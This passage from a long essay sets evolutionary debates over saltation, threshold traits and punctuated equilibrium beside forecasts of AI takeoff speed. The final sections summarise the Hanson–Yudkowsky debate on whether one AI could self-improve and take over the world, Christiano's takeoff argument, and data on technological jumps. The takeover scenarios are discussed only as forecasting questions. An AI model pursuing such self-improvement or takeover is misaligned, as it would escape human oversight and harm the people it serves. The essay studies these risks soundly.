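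The rest of the limb adjusts as it grows. Blood vessels branch towards tissue that is short of oxygen, and nerve fibres survive where they reach something to connect to, so an extra toe can get both without a separate mutation for each. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart count this exploratory growth among the features of development that make evolution easier. Bones can respond similarly. Two families of fish independently evolved a new joint between the throat jaws and the base of the skull, and Nuño de la Rosa and Müller report that changes in muscle forces during growth caused it.

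This weakens the second premise of the case against saltation, that a large mutation disturbs many traits that have to work together. Development can change those traits together so that they still fit.

But a body whose parts fit together may still function badly. Alberch studied malformed animals, such as conjoined twins and one-eyed embryos, though he did not think they could found new lineages. Selection works so strongly against them that he thought the regular patterns in their malformations must come from development. Galis, van Alphen and Metz raise a related puzzle in *Why Five Fingers?*. They knew of no lineage that had regained limbs or digits after losing them, even though mutations for extra digits exist. As Nuño de la Rosa and Müller summarise it, their explanation is that such mutations have side effects, because the genes that influence the number of digits also influence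 other parts of the body.

### Wright's guinea pigs

Ordinary guinea pigs have three toes on each hind foot. In *The Origin of a Polydactylous Race of Guinea-Pigs* (1906), Castle described breeding a race with a fourth hind toe from one animal born in 1901. Since guinea pigs generally either have the toe or lack it, this looks like a clear case of a jump.

Sewall Wright crossed a four-toed strain with a three-toed one. Nearly all the offspring had three toes, and about a quarter of the next generation had four, as expected if a single gene controlled the fourth toe. Further crosses ruled that out. In 1934 Wright concluded that several genes, each with a small effect, combined with conditions in the womb to determine an underlying quantity, and that the fourth toe grew only when this quantity passed a critical value. Biologists call the underlying quantity liability and the toe a threshold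 trait, which is either present or absent even though the genes and liability behind it vary by small amounts.

Jenkins (2024), in *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance*, credits Wright with the first threshold model of this kind. The model also explained why only some members of an inbred strain had the extra toe, though all had practically the same genes. Wright's suspected causes were differences in a foetus's position in the womb and its blood supply, and he also allowed for chance. If a strain's average liability is close to the threshold, small differences like these will push some animals over it but not others.

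The effect on a population can be surprisingly uneven. Suppose that liability follows a bell curve, and that selection gradually raises the average while the spread stays the same:

| Average liability, in standard deviations from the threshold | Animals with the extra toe |
|---|---|
| 3 below | 0.1% |
| 2 below | 2% |
| 1 below | 16% |
| At the threshold | 50% |
| 1 above | 84% |
| 2 above | 98% |

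The underlying change is the same size from each row to the next. The first step adds only about two percentage points, while the two steps on either side of the threshold add 34 each. As with EQU in the Avida experiments, the change would look abrupt to someone who recorded only the most common form. Some researchers explain the sudden appearance of abilities in neural networks in a similar way.

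Measuring liability directly would give advance notice of the switch, but Jenkins argues that nobody can do this in the classical model, because liability combines too many genes and environmental factors. Researchers have had more success with simpler traits. In fission yeast, they used a fluorescent sensor to follow the activity of the enzymes that trigger cell division. Cells below a certain level of activity did not divide, and above that level the proportion dividing rose steeply. This worked because they already knew which enzymes to watch. For a toe or a disease, researchers often don't know enough about the causes to choose what to measure.

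### Jumps that biologists accept

The least controversial jumps are in plants. During the nineteenth century, an American cordgrass that had reached England crossed with the native species. The hybrid was sterile because its two sets of chromosomes did not match well enough to pair when it made pollen and eggs. By the 1890s, the chromosomes of some hybrid had doubled, giving each one a partner, and a fertile new species was spreading across the mudflats. Its chromosome number and its ability to breed with either parent species had changed abruptly, but its leaves, roots and salt tolerance had not, since both parents were already cordgrasses. Even this kind of jump needs favourable circumstances, because the first plant with doubled chromosomes may have no mate of its own kind. It helps if the plant can fertilise itself or, like cordgrass, spread through underground stems.

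Hybrids can also have more extreme traits than either parent without any change in chromosome number. For example, two species might differ at four genes that affect height, each with a tall and a short version. One species has the tall version of the first two genes and the other has the tall version of the last two, so they are equally tall. If their hybrids breed with one another, about one in 256 offspring will inherit two copies of the tall version of every gene and outgrow both species. *Transgressive Hybrids as Hopeful Monsters* proposes that such plants and animals sometimes start new lineages. It describes this as ordinary population genetics, since the hybrid only combines variants that had already undergone selection in the parent species.

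Endosymbiosis, in which one organism comes to live permanently inside another, produced much larger changes. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that use oxygen to release energy from food, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago. Chloroplasts, which plants use to capture sunlight, have a similar history. In each case, the host acquired a complex ability that its ancestors had never evolved. But the bacteria had evolved that ability long before, and the merger took a long time. Most of the bacterial genes disappeared or moved into the host's chromosomes, and human mitochondria now have only 37 genes.

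In some snails, a single gene reverses the direction in which the shell coils. The mother's version of the gene matters, because material in her egg tilts the embryo's early cell divisions to one side or the other. A reversed snail is a mirror image of its relatives, internal organs included. Snails of opposite coil often have trouble mating, since their genital openings are on opposite sides, so this one mutation may help to split a species in two. The mutation changes the orientation of the whole body at once, but it adds no new organ.

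Three-spined sticklebacks show how a mutation can have a large effect on one part of the body without damaging the rest. Marine sticklebacks have a pair of pelvic spines, which many lake populations have lost. In several cases this happened because the fish are missing a stretch of DNA that switches on a gene called *Pitx1* in the pelvis. The gene itself is intact and still works elsewhere, including in the jaw. Fish from a spineless population grew pelvic spines when researchers put the missing switch back. A major part of the skeleton could disappear this way only because the switch affected little else. Losing a structure is also much easier than evolving one. Other genes of smaller effect influence how much of the pelvis remains.

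The Mexican axolotl, a salamander that keeps its gills and breeds in the water, looks more like a gain. *Microarray analysis of a salamander hopeful monster reveals transcriptional signatures* treats it as a hopeful monster and notes that a few mutations in important developmental genes can change an animal dramatically. But the axolotl's relatives already have gills and a swimming tail as larvae and lose them when they change into land-living adults, so a salamander that skips this change keeps a complete set of organs for living in water.

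### Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

The best-documented jump occurred in the laboratory of Richard Lenski, who also led the Avida experiments. In 1988 he founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh medium, where it grows back over six or seven generations. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* explains that every 500 generations the laboratory also freezes samples, which researchers can revive later.

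The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. Their medium also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* traces the excess citrate to a recipe from 1950, in which it helped penicillin kill unwanted cells. Later laboratories copied the recipe for other purposes and never reduced the citrate. Lenski's populations therefore had a large supply of unused food from the beginning.

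For years, the populations improved steadily and in much the same way. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a typical population became about 70 per cent fitter over 50,000 generations, and any two typically differed by only a few per cent. But after about 31,500 generations, one population began to grow on citrate. It then reached about four times its previous density.

*E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was active only without oxygen. The decisive mutation was a copying error that duplicated a stretch of roughly 3,000 DNA letters and placed the new copy of the gene beside a switch that works when oxygen is present. The bacteria could already process citrate once it was inside, so they could now grow on it, though the first citrate users did so very weakly.

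Lenski's group tested whether the bacteria's history mattered by reviving samples from different points in the population's past and letting them evolve again. If the mutation had simply been a rare accident, samples of every age should have produced citrate users at about the same rate. Instead, citrate users reappeared only in cultures started with bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier change in the population had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

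Part of the preparation involved citrate synthase, an enzyme that cells use to get energy from food. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* found that an earlier mutation had made it more active. This helped the bacteria live on acetate, a waste product of their growth on glucose, and later helped the weak first citrate users survive. Once their descendants grew well on citrate, the same mutation became a handicap, and new mutations reduced the enzyme's activity again. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that citrate users moved to a medium with no glucose grew slowly and erratically at first, but did much better after 2,500 generations.

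The preparation was more complicated than this, however. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* reports the effects of adding the decisive mutation to bacteria from many stages of the experiment. The mutation was already slightly helpful in the original ancestor, but other mutations available early on helped much more by improving glucose use, so any citrate user would probably have lost out to bacteria with those mutations. The decisive mutation then became harmful for a time. It had a good chance of spreading only after further mutations had made it helpful again and improvements in glucose use had become harder to find.

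Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the weight others place on history. When their group selected directly for growth on citrate, bacteria that could use it evolved within 100 generations. This is good evidence that the ability never required many mutations. It doesn't invalidate the replay experiments, which used conditions like those of the original experiment, where glucose was available every day. How long the jump took to appear depended on what else the bacteria could gain from in the meantime.

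### What biologists rejected

Theißen, who defends hopeful monsters, bases much of his case on homeotic mutants, in which one organ grows in the place of another. One variety of shepherd's purse, a common weed, has four extra stamens (the organs that make pollen) in place of petals. It grows wild alongside the ordinary form in parts of Germany. It can manage without petals to attract insects because shepherd's purse mostly fertilises itself. Theißen argues that mutants like this, though usually at a disadvantage, could occasionally found a lineage with a new type of flower.

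This is reasonable evidence against the view that large changes in form are always fatal, but it does much less to explain how stamens first evolved. The mutant grows its extra stamens from instructions its ancestors already had, and a plant without those instructions could not have produced stamens by changing one gene. A large change can therefore be viable without being a complex adaptation made in one step. The same objection applies to the theory that a single mutation gave humans language, so its proponents have to show that most of what language needs was already in place.

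Goldschmidt proposed two ways in which a hopeful monster might arise. One was a "systemic" mutation, which would rearrange the chromosomes so thoroughly that a new kind of organism resulted. Geneticists have abandoned this idea, which went together with his rejection of the usual idea of a gene. The other was a mutation in genes that control the rate or course of early development. Mutations of roughly this sort do occur, and some have spread in nature, but biologists still reject his further claim that they normally account for the origin of major groups.

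Recent reviews disagree about how much the accepted cases matter. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller think that biologists have often overlooked how far Alberch's work conflicts with strict gradualism, and that evolutionary theory needs to explain how new forms arise as well as how selection preserves them. *Transgressive Hybrids as Hopeful Monsters* is more conservative, and holds that research has repeatedly confirmed that ordinary population genetics can explain novelty. The evidence here doesn't require a choice between them, since an embryo's development can give a mutation an abrupt effect while the mutation still spreads or disappears according to ordinary population genetics.

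It is harder to say how often large mutations have founded lineages in the wild. *Evidence of Repeated and Independent Saltational Evolution*, a study of sphinx moths, argues that this has happened more than once in a single genus, but also says that cases are hard to find in living species. A mutant usually has to breed with normal individuals, and selection is likely to work against the offspring. The study also calls for genetic mapping to find out how many genes produced each apparent jump. Without it, biologists can't tell whether a gap between two species reflects a single large mutation or many small ones whose intermediate forms have died out.

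## Why punctuated equilibrium is not saltation

The fossil record has gaps of the same kind. A new species often appears in a layer of rock with no intermediate forms below it, and Darwin thought this was perhaps the "gravest objection" to his theory. He answered that rocks preserve only a small part of life's history. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed another answer in *Punctuated Equilibria*. They argued that most species change little once they exist, and that most change in form happens in short episodes when a small population branches off from its parent species. Such episodes rarely leave fossils. But they were short only by geological standards, and the theory did not need larger mutations than Darwin had in mind.

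### Eldredge and Gould's argument

Eldredge and Gould attacked a view they called phyletic gradualism, in which a whole population slowly and evenly turns into a new species across most of its range. If species usually arose this way, a complete rock record would contain a long series of finely graded fossils, and any break in the series would mean that some rock was missing. They complained that this made the view almost impossible to refute. They cited a 1970 study of fossil snails that attributed an apparent jump to a probable pause in sediment deposition, without offering any geological evidence of the pause.

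Their alternative came from biologists who studied living species, especially Ernst Mayr. On Mayr's account, a new species usually begins as a small population cut off at the edge of its parent species' range. It adapts to local conditions and eventually can no longer breed with the parent species. This transition involves few individuals in a small area and takes a short time, so palaeontologists will seldom find fossils from it. If the new species later spreads into its ancestor's territory, it will appear suddenly and fully formed in the rocks there. It should also differ most from its ancestor when it first appears, whereas two species that diverged slowly would start out almost identical.

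Eldredge's best example was a trilobite, an extinct sea animal whose eyes had lenses arranged in vertical rows. In the shallow sea that then covered the interior of North America, the trilobites had 18 rows for a long period. Forms with 17 rows then replaced them, and forms with 15 replaced those. Both changes look like jumps in the interior rocks because the intermediates lived elsewhere. In rocks from the edge of the sea, in what is now New York, Eldredge found an early population in which some animals had all 18 rows, others had a partly reduced first row, and a few had lost that row. A similarly variable population preceded the later change to 15.

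Gould later summed up the importance of these long periods without change in the slogan "stasis is data". Palaeontologists had often seen an unchanging species as a failure to find evolution, and so not worth reporting. But Eldredge and Gould admitted that there was "little hard evidence" for either view in 1972, and that fossils alone could not show which was right.

Eldredge and Gould also had to explain long-term trends, such as the gradual loss of toes in the horse family. If individual species hardly change, such trends must have another source. They suggested that new species branch off in many directions, and those that happen to differ in a useful direction do better than the rest.

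### How long a burst lasts

Supporters of punctuated equilibrium generally estimate that a burst of change lasts 50,000 to 100,000 years. That is 50,000 to 100,000 generations for an animal with a one-year generation, and 10,000 to 20,000 for one with a five-year generation. Even at the slow rate Nilsson and Pelger assumed for the eye, 0.005 per cent a generation, a feature could grow about twelvefold in 50,000 generations.

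A 50,000-year burst is 1 per cent of the history of a species that lasts five million years. It can easily be missing from the rocks, because at any one place sediment often stops building up or erodes away. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* (Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that a typical section of rock records only 3 to 30 per cent of the time it spans.

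The theories therefore make different claims about the intermediates:

| Theory | Time for a new form to arise | Size of the heritable changes | Intermediate forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phyletic gradualism | Often millions of years | Small | Widespread and long-lasting |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Tens of thousands of years | Small changes are enough | Confined to a small area for a short time |
| Saltation | One or a few generations | Large | Never existed |

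### Why people confused the two

The 1972 paper did not try to revive saltation, and said in a footnote that belief in it had collapsed in the 1930s. Gould later blurred the distinction between punctuated equilibrium and saltation. In a 1977 essay he predicted that biologists would largely vindicate Goldschmidt, the advocate of hopeful monsters. In 1980 he declared the modern synthesis effectively dead as a general theory and again wrote sympathetically about Goldschmidt. He thought a mutation affecting early development might produce the essential feature of a new adaptation, which selection would then build on, but he did not think a complex organ could arise complete in one step.

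This proposal was separate from punctuated equilibrium, and either could be true without the other. But Gould defended both, and both involved abrupt change, so some biologists concluded that the bursts in punctuated equilibrium took a single generation. Creationists also quoted him as admitting that no transitional fossils exist. Gould found this infuriating, and replied that transitional forms are usually missing between species but abundant between larger groups. In an essay for the *Virginia Quarterly Review*, Eldredge described himself as "more or less a knee-jerk neo-Darwinian" who credits adaptation to natural selection.

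In *Taking the temperature of punctuated equilibrium on its semicentennial*, Yacobucci, Schopf and Goldsmith (2025) find that many critiques of the theory still rest on misreadings of it.

### The population geneticists' reply

In 1982 the population geneticists Brian Charlesworth, Russell Lande and Montgomery Slatkin argued that ordinary selection could explain both the bursts and the pauses. Experiments and breeding had shown that selection can change a population far faster than most fossil lineages change. Crosses between related species also tend to show that many genes contribute to their differences, which would be unexpected if a single large mutation had separated them.

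A burst requires little selection. Suppose the animals that breed in each generation are larger than average by only a fiftieth of a standard deviation, and their offspring inherit half of this difference. The average then rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation per generation, and by ten standard deviations in 1,000 generations, provided that new mutations keep up the supply of variation. By then the largest of the original animals would be smaller than the smallest of their descendants. If the animals breed once a year, the whole change takes 1,000 years, which is usually too short to see in the fossil record.

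Evolution by small steps can also have long pauses without any change in how mutation or selection works. In 1985 Lande modelled a population on one fitness peak, separated from another peak by a valley. The expected wait before the population crossed the valley by chance grew roughly exponentially with population size, but the crossing was short by comparison. This gives a punctuated pattern, although no generation differs much from the one before.

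Chance in small populations probably seldom does this in nature. Eldredge and Gould relied on Mayr's idea that a small isolated population could undergo a "genetic revolution", but later research did not support it. Coyne's *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (2021) points out that experimenters have repeatedly reduced populations to very few individuals, sometimes only two, without ever seeing even the beginnings of a separate species. This is evidence against the mechanism Eldredge and Gould proposed, but not against the pattern they described, which selection could produce on its own.

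### What fossil lineages show

Alan Cheetham ran the most influential early test, on *Metrarabdotos*, a genus of bryozoans (tiny colonial animals that build hard skeletons). From 1986 he compared 46 skeletal features across a series of Caribbean fossil populations. Species fluctuated slightly for millions of years, while the differences between one species and the next were much larger. Cheetham and Jeremy Jackson also checked that, in living bryozoans, species identified by their skeletons matched those identified by their genes.

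Cheetham's samples were on average about 160,000 years apart, so a transition lasting tens of thousands of years could fall between two of them. His study could show that change was concentrated in short periods, but not how large the individual steps were. In 2020 Kjetil Voje and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that even the result that change was concentrated at branching depended on how one handled missing measurements and combined different kinds of traits.

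Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, fitted three statistical models of how a trait changes to 251 series of measurements from 53 lineages. In stasis, the trait's average fluctuates around a fixed value. In a random walk, each change is as likely to go up as down, but the changes add up, so the average can wander far from where it started. In directional change, the steps tend to go one way. Hunt recorded which model fitted each series best, with a penalty for extra complexity.

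Larger surveys followed, by Hunt, Melanie Hopkins and Scott Lidgard in 2015 and by Voje in 2016:

| Survey | Series | Stasis | Directional change | Random walk or a more complex pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 251 | nearly half | 5% | nearly half (random walks only) |
| 2015 | 709 | 38% | 9% | 53% |
| 2016 | 450 | 34% | 12% | 54% |

The last two surveys are not fully independent because they share some data. All three found that sustained change in one direction is rare, which counts against phyletic gradualism. They give only partial support to punctuated equilibrium, since stasis throughout a series was common but accounted for less than half of cases. The 2015 survey also tested mixed patterns and found stasis in at least part of 63 per cent of its series. Longer series were less likely to show stasis.

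These classifications are less certain than the percentages suggest. Each series had between 6 and 114 samples, and in slides for a Paleontological Society short course, Hunt estimated that sampling error made up on average 44 per cent of the variation within a series. *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* (Ergon, 2026) shows that realistic measurement errors make it very hard to estimate how much the steps vary in size, which can lead researchers to over- or underestimate directional change. Hunt's results also varied by type of trait, with gradual trends more common in body size than in shape (*The multiple directions of evolutionary change*, 2008).

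Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "stasis". Lieberman and Strotz (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, conclude that the vast majority of recent studies strongly support the theory, and attribute most challenges to changed definitions. *Approaches to Macroevolution* defines stasis as negligible net change and reports that rates of change in fossil lineages are generally closer to stasis than to a random walk. A lineage that wanders a short distance could therefore support the theory under that definition but count against it under Hunt's classification. Some biologists would rather drop the terms "stasis" and "punctuated equilibrium".

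### Do bursts happen at branching points?

Surveys of single lineages can't show whether change speeds up when species split. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, tackled this with family trees. Their model divides the change along each branch of a tree into two parts:

total change = rate × time + spike

The spike is an amount of change that does not depend on how long the branch lasts. Suppose a lineage changes by 0.01 units per million years and each split adds a spike of 0.2. A branch lasting ten million years accumulates 0.30 units, and one lasting a million years accumulates 0.21. Without spikes, the longer branch would change ten times as much as the shorter one. The model also adds a spike for each split that is hidden because one of the two lineages died out. A statistical test compares this model with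 one that has no spikes.

Douglas and colleagues found evidence of spikes in a family of ancient enzymes, in the Indo-European languages and in cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses. The cephalopod data covered 27 living and 52 fossil species, and in their model, spikes accounted for 99 per cent of the change in the animals' bodies.

The claim that this work "removes all doubt" that rapid change almost always coincides with branching, quoted in the University of Auckland press release *Octopus, squid study yields new evidence on evolution* (2025), goes too far. The paper acknowledges that other studies have rejected the hypothesis for some groups. Hunt told Quanta Magazine, for *The Sudden Surges That Forge Evolutionary Trees*, that the team had used just over a dozen datasets, when there are probably hundreds of fossil datasets to test. The method also infers the spikes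 from each branch's total change. A burst halfway along a branch would add to that total just as a burst at its start would, so the result is better evidence that change is uneven than that it happens when branches split.

The researchers call the pattern "saltative branching", which could mislead readers because the spikes need not be saltations. They explain that "instantaneous" depends on the timescale, and that a day is an instant on the scale of millennia. A spike could contain thousands of generations of ordinary selection. Mark Pagel, an evolutionary biologist who was not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine that he regards the bursts as very rapid adaptation.

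There is still little direct fossil evidence on how much change happens at branching. In 2013 Hunt studied *Poseidonamicus*, a genus of small deep-sea crustaceans, using 51 fossil populations from 14 lineages. Nearly all the change in one measure of shell shape seemed to happen at branching, compared with almost none for another measure of shape and about half for body size. The margins of error for the last two estimates ran from almost none of the change to almost all of it.

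Even a firm association between branching and rapid change would not show that branching causes the change. Palaeontologists identify fossil species by their form, so they may give a lineage a new name because it changed quickly. They can rule this out where the old species carries on beside the new one, as it did with some of Eldredge's trilobites. Another explanation, proposed by the biologist Douglas Futuyma, is that local populations may adapt quickly all the time, but interbreeding with their neighbours usually erases the differences. When a population becomes a separate species, interbreeding stops and the differences last. On this view, branching preserves changes that would have happened anyway.

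### Why species stay the same

If selection can transform a population in 1,000 generations, it is puzzling that so many species look much the same for millions of years. Living populations usually have plenty of heritable variation and often experience strong selection. Eldredge and Gould thought that species resist change because development and gene combinations buffer them against disturbance, but later evidence went against this explanation.

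One likely cause of stasis is that short-term changes cancel out. If a dry decade favours birds with larger beaks and a wet decade favours smaller ones, beaks may evolve quickly in both decades and end up where they started. De Lisle and Svensson (2025) observe in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships* that measured rates of evolution typically fall as researchers measure them over longer intervals. Such reversals would help explain this pattern. Species may also follow their preferred habitat when the climate shifts, so they do not need to adapt. Selection for a fixed optimum could hold a trait steady too, but tests on fossil series have not supported this as a general explanation. Biologists do not agree on how much each of these possible causes contributes.

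### What an abrupt record can and can't show

The speed of an evolutionary change does not reveal the size of its steps. A burst of 50,000 years could contain one large mutation, thousands of small ones or a mixture. A gradual change in the fossil record could also come from a large mutation. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage takes roughly 2,000 generations to spread, so even if it alters the body drastically, the population's average will shift gradually as more animals carry it. To determine the size of the steps, researchers would have to look at individuals or their genes. An AI forecaster who cites punctuated equilibrium as a precedent for one enormous advance is therefore going beyond the theory. It is a better precedent for a long lull followed by a quick run of small improvements.

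Missing data can also make steady change look like a jump. Suppose a species' shells lengthen by one millimetre every 100,000 years, and no sediment survives from a 400,000-year period. Shells just above and below the gap may lie a few centimetres apart in the rock, yet they will differ in length by four millimetres. Anyone who assumes that the rock built up at a constant rate will conclude that the shells lengthened suddenly.

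Hohmann and colleagues studied this effect by simulating both the evolution of a trait and the formation of tropical limestone over two million years or more. Gaps in the rock made gradual change in one direction look punctuated. The length of the longest gap mattered more than the total missing time, so a record with many short gaps could be more faithful than an equally incomplete one with a single long gap. The gaps did not distort stasis, since a species that has not changed looks the same on both sides of a gap. But an earlier simulation found that if researchers measure too few fossils from each layer, the noise can make any pattern look like stasis.

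Something similar has happened with real fossils. In 1983 researchers reported that a lineage of foraminifera, single-celled sea organisms with shells, had evolved unusually fast for about 600,000 years. A later study found that sediment had built up unusually slowly during that period, so the change was recorded in a thin layer of rock, and that the burst disappeared once the dates were corrected.

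Very few fossil records are detailed enough to show the steps within a burst of evolutionary change. One comes from an ancient lake in Nevada, where sediment settled in yearly layers as sticklebacks moved in and lost much of their bony armour. In 2008 Hunt, Michael Bell and Matthew Travis showed that the fish changed quickly at first and then more slowly, as one would expect of a population approaching a new optimum. In an ordinary rock section, with samples many thousands of years apart, the loss of armour would have looked like a sudden change between one sample and the next.

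## First view: AI, like life, should improve in small steps

Forecasters who expect AI to improve step by step argue mostly from the history of technology and from what investors would pay for, and rarely from biology. Still, parts of their reasoning resemble the biologists' case for gradualism, and one of them, the economist Robin Hanson, has briefly appealed to biology.

### Hanson's many small innovations

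In late 2008, Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI could rapidly improve itself and take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and eventually bursts out to dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the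 small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it arrives in a few big pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that most innovation consists of many little things, with a bigger one once in a while. His example was locomotives, whose record performance rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He then said that in the data on competition between organisms, firms and nations, too, "it's really lots of little things". This is about as close as these forecasters come to arguing directly from biology. Hanson did not say which biological data he meant, but Orr's simulations, with a few large steps and many small ones, fit his description.

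However, two distributions can both consist mostly of small steps and still differ greatly in how often a giant step occurs. In Orr's exponential distribution, only about one step in 22,000 is more than ten times the average. Hanson thinks the value of tools follows a power law, in which very large values are much more common. In one such distribution, steps of at least a given size become a quarter as common each time that size doubles, and about one step in 400 is more than ten times the average.

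Hanson also proposed a test. If a field's progress is unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should attract an unusually large share of citations. In *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, Hanson (2018) pointed to research showing that citations are distributed in nearly the same way in most fields, after adjusting for each field's average. He expected recent machine learning to look the same and said he would change his mind if it didn't. But he noted that citations might depend only on how a paper ranks within its field. If so, the best paper could receive the same share whether it was twice or a thousand times as valuable as the next. He thought this unlikely, but it seems a serious worry, since researchers choose what to cite from the papers available on their subject.

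In the 2019 interview, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, partly because he thought progress was not lumpy enough to bring it suddenly. AI's progress since then makes that estimate look far too long. His mistake was to assume that small innovations would keep coming at about the old rate. They can arrive quickly, so AI's fast progress doesn't refute his claim about them.

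Hanson has remained sceptical that one AI will suddenly take over. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he put the chance of this at much less than 1 per cent. It would need a single, very large advance that improved abilities broadly and that one project kept secret for a long time, and he thinks each of these features is rare. But they may not be independent, because a method that broadly improved an AI's abilities would give its discoverers an unusually strong reason to keep it secret.

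### Christiano's slightly worse version

Christiano (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so if many groups are trying to build an extremely powerful AI, one of them should build a slightly weaker one first. That weaker AI would also be enormously valuable, so it would already have changed the world a great deal by the time the more powerful one arrived.

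He illustrated this with investment. Suppose a company can raise a billion dollars to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, raising half as much for an AI that could only transform the world would almost certainly have been worthwhile, because it would have earned six months of enormous profits. The blogger Scott Alexander summarises the idea in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* as "slightly less cool versions of cool things are still pretty cool".

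Christiano's investors play the same role as the rewards for simpler operations in the Avida experiments. Both support the intermediate stages, so the final ability doesn't have to be reached in one step.

Christiano's argument, unlike biological gradualism, does not limit how far a new design can differ from its parent. The slightly weaker AI that comes before a powerful one could work by a completely different method, as long as people found it useful. His argument also depends on developers trying to make AI useful. He allows that qualities nobody is trying to improve can change very fast, which is how he answers the example of chimpanzees and humans.

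### How often technology jumps

If Hanson and Christiano are right, large jumps in technology should be uncommon. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), substantially updated in 2020, tried to find out how common they are. The group looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, and gathered 38 records of performance from about 21 areas, such as the longest bridge span and the fastest Atlantic crossing. They counted a new entry as a jump if it was at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and as a large jump if it was at least a hundred years ahead.

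They found 88 jumps, spread over 20 of the 38 records. Many of these records were so short or erratic that a new entry could easily land far from the trend, so the researchers also judged whether each jump was a clear break with the past. Only 20 were, and 14 of those were large. Ten events caused the 14:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
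| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | about 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
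| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power of explosives, weight for weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic case. Grace, the study's lead researcher, notes in the summary *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in how much destruction a given sum of money could buy, although the evidence was weak. The project that developed the bomb cost about $23 billion in 2018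 prices.

There is a theoretical reason to expect small steps. AI Impacts imagines that a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Speed might jump when one of them succeeded, but value for money would hardly change because the new gun would cost so much more. This argument holds only if gunmakers know about the threshold in advance. Grace notes that by the time anyone realised nuclear weapons were possible, they were already worth developing on a huge scale.

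Other jumps were in qualities that few people needed. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. The Paris Gun could shoot 25 miles into the air, but its shells carried a small payload and it could hit only a target the size of a city. Records of a product's features, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other records averaged 0.7. This roughly fits Christiano's argument, since people usually care more about a product's overall usefulness than about any one feature. But Grace did not test whether a quality improves more smoothly when people work harder on it.

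Clear jumps of a century or more appeared in 32 per cent of the records. That is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for jumps, but jumps were still more common than Grace had expected. There was about one such jump per thousand years of each record, and on average these jumps made up 14 per cent of a record's total progress. The 14 per cent figure is more relevant to AI takeoff, where the question is whether one particular stretch of progress, from modest systems to very powerful ones, will happen all at once. A 14 per cent chance of that would be well worth worrying about.

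The ten-year minimum is also a poor fit for AI, which can change enormously in five years. A system that arrived five years ahead of the trend would not have counted as a jump. The count included two records of AI performance, in chess and image recognition, and neither had a jump of ten years or more.

### An argument from saltation

Hardly anyone argues directly that AI will improve gradually because biologists rejected saltation. A long survey of evolutionary analogies on the forum LessWrong only lists saltation and threshold traits as possible parallels to thresholds in AI. If anything, this parallel supports those who expect a jump, though the survey notes that threshold traits, such as the number of toes on a guinea pig, generally involve small changes.

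Reconstructed from the biology, the argument would go something like this:

1. Complex abilities in living things evolved through many small heritable changes.
2. This happened because a large random change to a working organism nearly always does harm, while small changes can help and accumulate.
3. A capable AI is also a complex design whose parts have to work together.
4. AI developers can't predict the effects of large changes much better than chance, so large changes will usually fail for them too.
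5. Therefore, AI will improve through many small changes in design.
6. A small change in design produces a small change in ability.
7. Therefore, AI's abilities will grow without large jumps.

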